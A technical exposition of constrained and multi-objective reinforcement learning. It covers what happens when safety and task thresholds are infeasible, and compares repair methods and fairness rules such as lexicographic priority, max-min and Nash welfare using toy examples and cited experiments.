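An ordinary primal-dual method finds suitable weights as a by-product. Let the agent maximise its task score subject to both thresholds, with multipliers $\lambda_T$ for task and $\lambda_S$ for safety. In each round, the sum of the two multipliers changes by at least

$$\eta\,(6 - V_T) + \eta\,(6 - V_S) = \eta\,(12 - V_T - V_S) \geq 2\eta,$$

because the two scores never add up to more than 10. The sum therefore grows forever. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, it reaches about 200 after 1,000 rounds. By then the task reward itself, which has a weight of 1, hardly matters, and the agent simply switches between A and B.

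The dual function, an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, shows the same thing. With $\lambda_S = L$ and $\lambda_T = L - 1$, A and B tie, and the bound is

$$D = 10L - 6(L-1) - 6L = 6 - 2L .$$

Once $L$ passes 3, the bound is below zero. No policy has a task score below zero, so no feasible policy exists. This gives a stopping rule, but only if the agent has maximised the Lagrangian. A poorly trained policy makes the bound look lower than it is, which can make a feasible problem look infeasible.

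### Two direct tests

A more direct test treats the problem as a game. Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, subtract each threshold from its objective, so that every constraint becomes "at least zero". The agent picks a policy, and an opponent picks the constraint on which that policy does worst. The value of the game is

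$$v = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\,\big(V_i^{\pi} - c_i\big).$$

The agent's best policy in this game meets all the constraints if and only if the game's value $v$ is at least zero. In the example, the best policy is the even mixture of A and B, and $v = -1$. The value also measures how far the thresholds are from being feasible. Here, lowering both by 1 makes them feasible. If the model is finite and known, a linear programme can compute $v$.

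Gattami and colleagues point out that a designer can also use the test to maximise a reward, by adding the constraint "reward at least $\delta$" and searching for the highest feasible $\delta$. In one of their simulations, the agent has three actions, each serving a different objective, and each objective requires its action to be chosen a third of the time. The only feasible policy picks all three equally often, and their learning algorithm settled on it after about 1,000 steps. The value of this game is exactly zero, so even a tiny estimation error could give the estimate the wrong sign.

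The second test comes from Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It works with two sets of occupancy measures: those that some policy can produce, and those that satisfy the constraints whether or not any policy can produce them. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the occupancy measure in the first set that best balances high reward against closeness to a reference point.
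2. Reflect the reference point through this occupancy measure, and find the nearest point in the second set.
3. Move the reference point by the difference between the results of steps 1 and 2.

If the constraints are feasible, the two results converge to the same point and the reference point stops moving. If not, a gap remains between the results, and the reference point keeps drifting by the same amount every round. This drift gives the displacement vector, the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them feasible.

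In the small example, the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities $(p_A, p_B, p_C)$. The closest policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the nearest point that meets both thresholds is about (0.576, 0.576, 0.061), whose entries add up to 1.21 and so can't be probabilities. Shifting the constraints by the difference between these two points lowers both thresholds from 6 to 5. For thresholds on averages, the algorithm also converges to the best policy under the shifted constraints.

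Because the test compares occupancy measures and not scores, its answer doesn't depend on the units of each objective. However, "closest" then means the smallest change in how the agent spends its time, which may not be what the user cares about. Grontas and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles, where 5% of moves go astray. They limited both the probability of collision and the length of the route. When the collision limit was too strict for the agent to reach its destination, the policy kept away from obstacles and approached the destination only if the agent was already near it. When they also tightened the limit on the route, the policy appeared to choose at random between a route that wasn't safe enough and wandering around in the open. This mixture is as close as the agent can get to both limits on average, but a user might not want either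 behavior.

### Infeasible, or only badly trained?

One policy that meets all the thresholds is enough to prove them feasible, but proving them infeasible requires ruling out every possible policy. A violation that persists for thousands of rounds is therefore weak evidence of infeasibility. In an example from *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a car learning to brake in an emergency violated its constraint after 50 training steps, but the problem had essentially disappeared after 10,000.

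Grontas and colleagues warn that, even with a known model, the drift in their algorithm can stall for many rounds at a value that isn't its limit, so it can be a misleading sign of whether the problem is feasible. They declare a problem infeasible only when the policy has almost stopped changing and still violates a constraint. With an ordinary primal-dual method, the policy may never settle enough for this check, because it can keep jumping between extremes whether or not the thresholds are feasible.

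In deep reinforcement learning, a designer can test whether the constraints are feasible by dropping the main reward and training only for the constraints, using the growing multipliers as weights. If several well-tuned runs all score far below the weighted sum of the thresholds, the thresholds are probably infeasible. If they score just below it, the designer can't tell whether the thresholds are slightly too high or the training slightly too weak.

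### Simple rules that disagree

Once the designer accepts that the thresholds are infeasible, some of them have to give way. Even in the small example, simple rules give different answers:

| Rule | Average (task, safety) | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared shortfalls | (5, 5) | both |
| Smallest worst shortfall | (5, 5) | both |
| Smallest total shortfall | anything from (6, 4) to (4, 6) | one at either end, both in between |
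| Fewest thresholds missed | (10, 0) to (6, 4), or (4, 6) to (0, 10) | one |
| Safety first, then task | (4, 6) | task |

Squaring the shortfalls makes two shortfalls of 1 better than one shortfall of 2, which is reasonable if harm grows faster than the shortfall. But if the thresholds are legal limits, choosing (5, 5) breaks two laws when the agent could have broken only one.

The policy that minimizes squared shortfalls also depends on the units. If the designer records task scores in units ten times smaller, so that A gives (100, 0) and the task threshold is 60, the rule selects (5.98, 4.02) in the original units, and nearly all of the shortfall is in safety. Putting safety first selects (4, 6) in the original units, whichever units the designer uses.

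A designer can also choose a repair without noticing. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, keeps every multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum, which stops it from growing without bound. Suppose the maximum is $M$. The multiplier that penalises a policy most is then $M$ for a missed threshold and zero for an exceeded one, so the problem becomes

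$$\max_{\pi}\ \ V_1^{\pi} - M \sum_i \big[c_i - V_i^{\pi}\big]_+ .$$

In the small example, with task as the main reward, capping the multiplier at any value above 1 leads to (6, 4). This point ties for the smallest possible total shortfall, and the task reward breaks the tie, so the whole shortfall is in safety. A cap below 1 leads to (10, 0). The cap also hides the clearest warning of infeasibility, because a multiplier that has reached its maximum looks stable.

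### Relaxing thresholds at a stated cost

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the training algorithm lower the thresholds itself, at a cost that the designer specifies. They adapt the idea from *Resilient Constrained Learning*, which applied it to supervised learning and named it after ecosystems that adapt to disruption. If $x_i$ is the amount by which the algorithm lowers threshold $i$, and $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the cost of doing so, the problem is

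$$\max_{\pi,\,\mathbf{x}}\ \ V_1^{\pi} - h(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \geq c_i - x_i \ \text{ for every constraint } i .$$

The algorithm should lower a threshold until the reward from lowering it a little further equals the extra cost. The multiplier measures that reward, so the condition for each lowered threshold is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = \lambda_i .$$

Ding and colleagues call a solution a "resilient equilibrium". They prove that one always exists if the cost function is smooth and convex, and that it is unique if the function is strictly convex.

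In the small example, let the agent maximise task with both thresholds at 6, and let the cost be $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared reductions. The outcome depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Average task score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 |

A high cost gives almost the same answer as the smallest squared shortfall. With a low cost, the agent gives up safety altogether.

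A squared penalty also lowers thresholds that the agent could have met. Suppose the only constraint is a safety score of at least 4, which the mixture scoring (6, 4) satisfies. With $\alpha = 1$, the algorithm lowers the threshold to 3.5 and the agent scores (6.5, 3.5). This happens because the penalty for a small reduction is close to zero, while task reward rises by 1 for each point of reduction. A fixed penalty per point avoids this if it exceeds the multiplier. With a penalty of 2 per point, the threshold stays at 4. The cap on multipliers described above is equivalent to a fixed penalty of this kind.

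The theory requires only that some policy meets the lowered thresholds with room to spare, not the original ones, as is usually assumed. The duality gap is then zero and the optimal multipliers are finite. Ding and colleagues give two algorithms that update the policy, thresholds and multipliers together. In the first, the average loss in reward net of relaxation cost and the average violation of the lowered thresholds both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, although individual policies can oscillate. The second uses each gradient to predict the next, and the policy itself converges. Its convergence proof also requires a strongly convex relaxation cost, which rules out a linear one. In addition, every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and all optimal policies must share the same state-visit frequencies. Both proofs cover finite problems with exactly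 computed values.

The experiments are small. In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the constraint required a value of 8, but the highest attainable was 5.56. With a very low relaxation cost, the first algorithm oscillated while the second converged. Another experiment used the monitoring problem, in which an agent divides its time between a base and two regions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the constraints required a total reward of 7 from one region, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and 9 from the other, which gives 1.2. Meeting them would take 70% of the agent's discounted time in the first region and 75% in the second. Both algorithms lowered both thresholds, one further than the other.

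Ding and colleagues also ran the second algorithm with and without relaxation on a larger version of the problem, a 10-by-10 grid. The policy with relaxation covered all three areas and earned more of the main reward than the policy without it, which never monitored the main area. This fits the small example, where growing multipliers outweigh the task reward.

### Converging to the closest feasible problem

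An augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty for shortfalls to the usual prices. In each round, the agent finds the policy that maximises

$$V_1^{\pi} - \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \big[\lambda_i + \eta\,(c_i - V_i^{\pi})\big]_+^2 ,$$

and each multiplier then changes by the ordinary rule with step size $\eta$. If the thresholds are feasible, this solves the original problem. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, prove that if they aren't, the method still converges, under conditions given below, to solutions of the "closest feasible problem". These solutions have the smallest possible sum of squared shortfalls and, among all those that do, the best value of the main objective.

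The small example, with both thresholds at 6 and $\eta = 1$, shows how this can happen while the multipliers grow without limit:

| Round | Task multiplier | Safety multiplier | Average (task, safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (5.5, 4.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (5, 5) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | (5, 5) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | (5, 5) |

From the second round on, both multipliers rise by 1 per round, and safety's stays 1 higher than task's. Task also has a weight of 1 as the main reward, so the two total weights are equal and favoring either one doesn't increase the weighted sum. The multipliers alone would leave A, B and all their mixtures tied, but the squared penalty keeps the agent at (5, 5).

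Andrews and colleagues show that, in general, the multipliers grow in the direction of the smallest possible shortfall. Each multiplier grows at a rate proportional to the shortfall on its constraint, so the designer can use the growth rates to see how far out of reach each threshold is. Some earlier work instead kept the multipliers bounded and raised the penalty towards infinity, but this tends to make the optimisation in each round numerically difficult.

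The proof assumes that the problem is convex, that no solution can move forever in one direction without making the objective or a constraint worse, and that the errors in each round shrink fast enough. A finite Markov decision process meets the first two conditions when the designer optimises the occupancy measure, because the possible occupancy measures form a bounded convex set. Optimising a neural network's parameters is not a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

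### Ranked constraints in a toy car

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) extends the augmented Lagrangian method to constraints of unequal importance. The extended method gives each constraint its own penalty and shrinks the ratio of the less important penalty to the more important one to zero. If the more important constraint is feasible by itself and the problem is convex, the method converges to solutions that satisfy that constraint exactly. Among these, it selects those that violate the less important constraint least, and then those with the best objective.

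The closest point in the small example moves as follows when safety is the more important constraint. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the task penalty to the safety penalty, the smallest weighted sum of squared shortfalls occurs at a task score of

$$4 + \frac{2\kappa}{1+\kappa} .$$

Equal penalties give (5, 5). As $\kappa$ shrinks to zero, the result approaches (4, 6), which is the safety-first answer.

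Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya tested the method on a simulated car, using imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, rather than reinforcement learning. The car drives around a closed track, and a pedestrian sometimes appears on a crosswalk. The more important constraint requires a car at speed $v$, with a free distance $d$ to the pedestrian, to brake at a rate of at least $v^2/(2d)$. The other limits total acceleration, including braking, to 2.5. The two conflict when the pedestrian appears too close for the car to stop within that limit. The simulated expert brakes at a random rate between 2 and 3, so it sometimes exceeds the limit and sometimes fails to stop in time.

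The network learned from 1,000 expert drives. These were the collision rates, with 2,000 test drives for the learned policies:

| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal importance | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the car collided more often than the expert because it could not brake as hard. When both constraints had equal importance, it violated each less than the expert did but satisfied neither completely. This result matches the (5, 5) in the small example.

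With no collisions in 2,000 drives, the true collision rate under the same conditions is probably below about 0.15%. But the drives all took place in one simple simulation, and the theorem doesn't cover the neural network that learned to drive. The experiment also didn't test a policy trained with only the pedestrian constraint, or one trained with a large fixed penalty for violating it. Either might have avoided collisions too, so the results show the benefit of putting pedestrians first but not of this particular method.

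### States from which it is too late

Constraints can also be impossible to satisfy from just a few states. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead and the car can't steer around them, it has not yet hit anyone, but it can't avoid a collision. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, the states from which the current policy will keep satisfying them.

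Such states also limit what an agent can achieve on average. If 1% of episodes begin with a pedestrian inside the stopping distance, no policy can keep the collision rate below 1%. If the limit is set lower than that, the Lagrange multiplier will keep growing however long the agent trains.

In their theory of feasibility, Yang and colleagues give two reasons why an agent ends up in an infeasible state. The first is an imperfect policy, like that of the car after 50 training steps. Further training usually increases the number of states from which a policy remains safe. The second is a badly designed constraint. They demonstrate this with a controller that plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. With a horizon of five steps and no condition on where the plan ends, the controller detected the danger too late. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could,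 but a violation was already unavoidable. A long enough horizon prevented this.

A better constraint can replace a long horizon. For the car, the designer can require the distance $d$ to the obstacle to satisfy

$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} ,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the strongest possible braking. A car that meets this condition can always continue to meet it by braking fully, so one condition on the present state takes the place of infinitely many on the future. Yang and colleagues call functions that do this "feasibility functions". The constraint used in training must be at least as strict as the real one at the current step, but an overly strict one rules out states from which the agent could have stayed safe. If $a_{\max}$ is half its true value, for example, the car has to keep twice the necessary distance.

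A constraint that applies in every state needs a separate multiplier for each state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate these multipliers with a neural network. They report that the ordinary update makes training oscillate severely, because an overshoot in one state spreads through the network to similar states. Their augmented Lagrangian version stabilised training, and its multipliers helped to identify risky states. Training is harder when the agent can't avoid a violation in some states, because the multipliers for those states have no finite value to converge to.

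### Constraints that inaction satisfies

A designer can rule out infeasibility in advance by making sure that one simple policy always satisfies every constraint. For example, if each constraint is an upper limit on some harm the agent causes, and the agent can always do nothing and cause no harm, then any number of these constraints are feasible together. If all the limits are above zero, doing nothing is strictly feasible, which keeps the multipliers finite.

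This works for prohibitions but not for demands. An agent that does nothing can't earn an average task score of 6 or spend a third of its time in each of two regions. In the grid of Grontas and colleagues, the conflict arose because the agent had to reach its destination as well as avoid obstacles. A designer who wants guaranteed feasibility has to turn such demands into rewards to maximise. In the small example, the designer could set a limit on harm and maximise the task score within it.

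The task and safety still conflict, but the agent now always resolves the conflict by giving up as much of the task as necessary. If the prohibitions are strict enough, the best permitted policy may be to do nothing. The agent then meets every constraint but is useless. No multiplier grows without bound in this case, so the designer has to detect the problem from the average reward.

Inaction also has to be harmless in every state the agent can reach. A moving car that does nothing keeps moving, so its fallback has to be braking, which is safe only when the car has room to stop. Doing nothing may also violate constraints that count harms the agent fails to prevent. For example, a reservoir operator who leaves the gates shut during heavy rain can cause a flood.

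### Who decides what gives way

Infeasible thresholds don't determine which requirement matters more, so every repair adds a judgement about priority. With squared shortfalls, whoever chose the units also set how much one shortfall counts against another, perhaps unknowingly. With capped multipliers, an engineer who only wanted stable training may have decided that only the safety requirement would be missed. Resilient relaxation makes the judgement explicit, but the designer still has to write the cost function, and Ding and colleagues simply tried several values of $\alpha$. In the toy-car study, the researchers ranked the pedestrian above the acceleration limit, which few people would dispute, but many choices are less clear.

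For the reservoir in the first section, a government might set both a minimum for irrigation and a maximum for flood risk. If no policy can meet both, the engineer still lacks the authority to choose between the farms and the town, just as when setting a flood penalty by hand. The engineer can report how far apart the requirements are and what each concession would achieve, so that the people who set the thresholds can revise them. When a car has to brake within a second, there is no time to consult anyone, so somebody has to decide which requirement to relax before such a system goes into use.

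## Ranking objectives or sharing fairly between them

If nobody will be available to choose a policy when objectives conflict, the designer has to build in a rule for picking one from the Pareto front. Some rules rank the objectives by importance. Others share fairly between them, which suits problems where each objective represents a person or group. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some neighbourhoods. When the engineers raise the weights for those neighbourhoods, the agent starts to neglect others.

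*Strict priority*, or lexicographic order, works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. The agent maximises the most important objective, then uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first, and so on:

$$\Pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1}} V_i^{\pi}, \qquad \Pi_0 = \Pi .$$

*Thresholded priority* sets a sufficient level $c_i$ for each objective except the last and compares $\min(V_i^{\pi}, c_i)$ in the same order. If the thresholds are feasible, the result is the same as for a constrained problem. If they aren't, the agent first gets as close as it can to the most important threshold.

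*Max-min* maximises the lowest value, and *Nash welfare* maximises the product of the values:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i V_i^{\pi} \qquad\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \prod_i V_i^{\pi} .$$

### Changing the units and the zero

In the small example, A gives task and safety scores of (10, 0), B gives (0, 10) and C gives (4, 4), and the agent may randomise. Suppose the designer now doubles the task scores, so that A gives (20, 0) and C gives (8, 4). Only the unit has changed, but some rules now choose a different policy:

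| Rule | Original units | Task scores doubled | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | no |
| Safety up to 4, then task | (6, 4) | (12, 4) | no |
| Max-min | (5, 5) | (6.7, 6.7) | yes, A's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 |
| Nash welfare | (5, 5) | (10, 5) | no |
| Equal weights | any mixture of A and B | (20, 0) | yes, always A |

If the agent picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the new averages are $(20p,\ 10(1-p))$. Max-min makes them equal, which gives $p = 1/3$. The product is $200p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, as before. Doubling one objective doubles the product for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Strict priority never compares one objective with another, so changing units has no effect as long as the designer converts any thresholds too. Max-min makes sense when the objectives share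 a natural unit, such as minutes of waiting on different roads, but it is hard to justify for a task score and a safety score.

Nash welfare depends instead on where each scale has its zero. If the designer adds 10 to every safety score in the original example, A gives (10, 10) and B gives (0, 20). The product is then highest when the agent always picks A. Max-min also switches to A, while strict priority and weighted sums are unaffected. Negative values are a worse problem because the product can favour larger losses: (−10, −10) gives 100, while (−1, −1) gives 1. In the bargaining theory behind the rule, the zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree. A designer could use the results of doing nothing or of the existing system as the zero, but has to justify that choice, much like the choice of a weight.

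### Learning a strict priority

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give two ways to train an agent with strict priorities. In the first, the agent learns a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the future reward for each objective. In each state, it chooses an action as follows:

1. Keep the actions whose estimate for the most important objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best.
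2. Among these, keep the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the next objective, and repeat for the rest.
3. Pick at random from the actions that remain.

When the agent updates its estimate for a lower objective, it considers only future actions that pass the filters for the higher ones. The 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári is the special case with tolerance $\tau = 0$. With zero tolerance, the lower objectives may never affect the agent's choice, because the estimates for two equally safe actions are rarely exactly equal.

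Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than the differences in value between actions. The designer usually can't know those differences in advance. For any tolerance, the eventual loss on each of the two most important objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, because the agent can use the tolerance again at every step. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10.

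The second way turns strict priority into a series of constrained problems. The agent maximises the first objective, then maximises the second while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first within a tolerance $\tau$ of the level it reached. The algorithm works on all the objectives at once, but adjusts the policy more slowly for the less important ones. The tolerance is needed here too, because no policy is strictly feasible if the threshold is the highest attainable level. In the small example, a tolerance of 0.5 gives (0.5, 9.5). The designer doesn't need to know how much safety is attainable, unlike in an ordinary constrained problem.

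Skalse and colleagues compared both approaches with three constrained methods in three environments. On a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent was moved in a random direction 10% of the time, a version of the first approach was the safest but earned no reward. Two versions of the second were about as safe as RCPO, the multiplier method described earlier, and earned more. At a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the agents got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though a designer who puts safety first might prefer that a car that can't learn to avoid collisions not drive at all.

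The main objection to strict priority is that it sacrifices any amount of a lower objective for a trivial gain on a higher one. If a fourth action gave (9, 9.99), an agent that put safety first would still choose B, with (0, 10). Defenders can reply that some priorities are absolute, as in the toy-car study, where the pedestrian came first. A tolerance above 0.01 would let the agent take the fourth action, but the designer would then have to decide how much safety is negligible, a decision strict priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

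### Why thresholds fail in Space Traders

When safety has a threshold, extra safety matters a great deal just below it and not at all above it, so small errors in an agent's estimates can have large effects.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a small task called Space Traders that shows this and a second problem. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. The agent chooses how to travel on each leg:

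| Way of travelling | Chance of surviving the leg | Average time outward | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The agent must complete at least 88% of missions and otherwise take as little time as possible. The best fixed plan is to go out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

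In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) trained a standard multi-objective Q-learning agent on this task 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. The agent ended with the best plan in only one run. In 13 runs, it chose to go out indirectly and return directly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 time units.

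This happens because the agent makes each decision locally. The direct route back from the second planet succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, and it is faster than the indirect route, so the agent always takes it. If the agent also went out directly, only 81% of missions would succeed, which is below the threshold, so it has to take the slow route out. The correct choice for the return leg depends on missions that failed on the way out, which an agent that has arrived safely doesn't take into account.

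Noise adds to the problem. In two runs, the agent ended with a plan that succeeds only 85% of the time. In another experiment, a plan with a true success rate of 81% had a lucky streak, and the agent briefly rated it as the best. In ordinary Q-learning, a small error usually leads to an action that is nearly as good, but near a threshold it can lead to one with very different results. Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, and tested three remedies with and without this change:

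| Method | Best plan found, constant learning rate | Best plan found, falling learning rate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | local decisions |
| Penalty for a failed mission | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after adding one intermediate state (constant rate) |
| Statistics from all missions | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 after swapping the two legs' travel times |
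| Choosing the whole plan in advance | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states |

Removing the noise from standard Q-learning made it choose the same wrong plan in all 20 runs. The last remedy removes local decisions, so its six failures at a constant learning rate must come from noise.

All these agents had to choose a fixed action in each state. An agent that may randomise can do much better. If it teleports outward with probability 0.8, otherwise goes out indirectly, and always returns indirectly, it succeeds in exactly 88% of missions and takes 11.2 time units on average. The linear programme for constrained problems finds this policy. Ding and colleagues recommend trying policy-gradient methods, which evaluate the policy as a whole, but point out that most of them produce randomised policies, which are unacceptable in some applications. Tercan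 and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a policy-optimisation method. They note that earlier methods for thresholded priorities had no theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

### Raising the lowest score

Max-min is equivalent to Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights and equal utopia values, so ordinary algorithms can't maximise it directly. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by learning weights:

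$$\max_{\pi}\min_i V_i^{\pi} \;=\; \max_{\pi}\min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi} \;=\; \min_{\mathbf{w}}\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

The first step works because a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest value. The second step uses the same duality as constrained problems. For fixed weights, the agent solves an ordinary single-objective problem, and the algorithm searches for the weights that minimize the best achievable weighted sum. In the small example, those weights are equal and give the correct max-min value of 5.

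A and B tie at the right weights, so the weights alone don't determine the policy, as with the multipliers in constrained problems. Park and colleagues break the tie with a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The agent then picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ now includes future bonuses and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's strength. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it picks A and B about 49.8% of the time each and C about 0.3%, so its average scores are just below (5, 5). If the task scores are doubled, the weight on task settles at about 0.329, slightly below one third, and the agent picks A a third of the time.

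Their algorithm decides how to change the weights by training about 20 copies of the network briefly, each with slightly different weights, and fitting a straight line to the results. In a simulated traffic junction with more cars from the north and south, the direction with the worst delays scored −1,455, compared with −2,397 for an agent trained on the average of the four directions. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. On a grid with two types of item to collect, the agent collected nearly everything, averaging 0.96 out of 1 and 2.88 out of 3. One policy is best for both objectives in that task, so they don't conflict, and the result shows that the method learns well but not that it divides fairly.

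Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, treat the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent who chooses the weights. Neither method can also keep costs within a limit. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, make this possible by adding Lagrange multipliers to the weights. They also prove that copies of the network are unnecessary, because the slope of the best weighted sum, including the bonus, with respect to a weight is the current policy's value on that objective. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of each value from its weight, then adjusts the weights so that they add up to one. Less is subtracted from the weights of objectives with low values, so weight shifts towards those objectives.

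In finite problems, the error in the weights and multipliers shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a level that depends on how accurately the agent solves each weighted problem. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the objectives are not redundant. The entropy bonus lowers the max-min value by at most $\beta \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the bonus. With $\beta = 0.01$, four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 1.4.

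Park and colleagues tested the constrained method on three larger tasks. The first was heating and cooling a building so that the least comfortable group of floors was as comfortable as possible, with a limit on energy. The second was a four-legged robot moving in two directions, also with an energy limit. The third was a junction with 16 lanes and a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. The table gives the lowest objective's score, with the cost in brackets, averaged over five runs:

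| Method | Building (limit 180) | Robot (limit 50) | Junction (limit 70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained max-min | 639.8 (178.7) | 92.2 (28.3) | −25,229 (69,147) |
| Constrained average | 620.9 (171.4) | 83.0 (47.8) | −27,830 (67,887) |
| Max-min, 2024 method | 653.6 (202.1) | 92.7 (111.7) | −21,527 (73,162) |
| Max-min, 2025 game | 664.3 (276.9) | 101.3 (620.7) | −19,700 (88,748) |

Only the first two methods met the limits. Of those two, constrained max-min had the better lowest score on all three tasks, by 3% on the building task and by 9 to 11% on the others. The robot used little more than half its energy allowance, so a better policy may exist. At the junction, the emissions limit left little room to improve fairness. Constrained max-min beat an agent choosing signals at random by only 8% on the worst lane, although the random agent exceeded the limit.

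Under max-min, an objective that the agent can barely affect can also determine which policy is chosen. Suppose one policy scores (5, 5, 1) on three objectives and another scores (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Max-min picks the second, giving up most of the first two objectives to raise the third by 0.1. If the third objective is stuck at 1 whatever the agent does, all policies that score at least 1 on the others tie. Fan and colleagues define the rule so that ties go to the policy with the best second-lowest value, then the best third-lowest, and so on. This breaks the ties when the third objective is stuck, but it doesn't change the choice in the first example. Dividing each score by the best attainable on that objective can help there, though the designer has to know those best scores. If they are 10, 10 and 1.1, the first policy's lowest rescaled score is 0.5 and the second's is 0.11, so max-min picks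 the first policy.

### Multiplying the scores

Nash welfare is less extreme. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, whose gradient is

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{V_i^{\pi}}\,\nabla V_i^{\pi} .$$

A learning algorithm can therefore train on a weighted sum, repeatedly updating each objective's weight to one divided by its current value. An objective at half the value of another gets twice the weight. In the three-objective case above, the product is 25 for (5, 5, 1) and about 1.3 for (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), so the objective that is hard to improve no longer decides the result.

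An efficient algorithm can find the best randomised policy for average returns in a finite, known model. Fan and colleagues instead want each run to be fair, which again favours C over the even mixture of A and B. They show that maximising the expected score of a single run is much harder, using an agent that receives items one at a time and must give each to one of several people who value them differently. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best division in every such problem.

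Their algorithm keeps a running total for each person and picks the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting both past and future rewards. They prove that the learning process converges, but the hardness result means the algorithm can't always reach a near-optimal policy efficiently. In two simulated environments, it did better than the best weighted sum and the best mixture of single-objective policies.

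Learning the rule by trial and error also gets harder as the number of parties grows. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on the total welfare lost during learning that grow exponentially with the number of parties. Part of this growth arises because welfare is measured as a product. If each of $n$ parties can collect up to $H$ in an episode, the product can reach $H^n$, so the bounds grow more slowly as a share of that maximum.

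### Fair policies for different preferences

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce fair policies for many sets of preferences. They use Gini welfare, which sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

$$\omega_1 V_{(1)} + \omega_2 V_{(2)} + \dots + \omega_d V_{(d)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_d > 0 .$$

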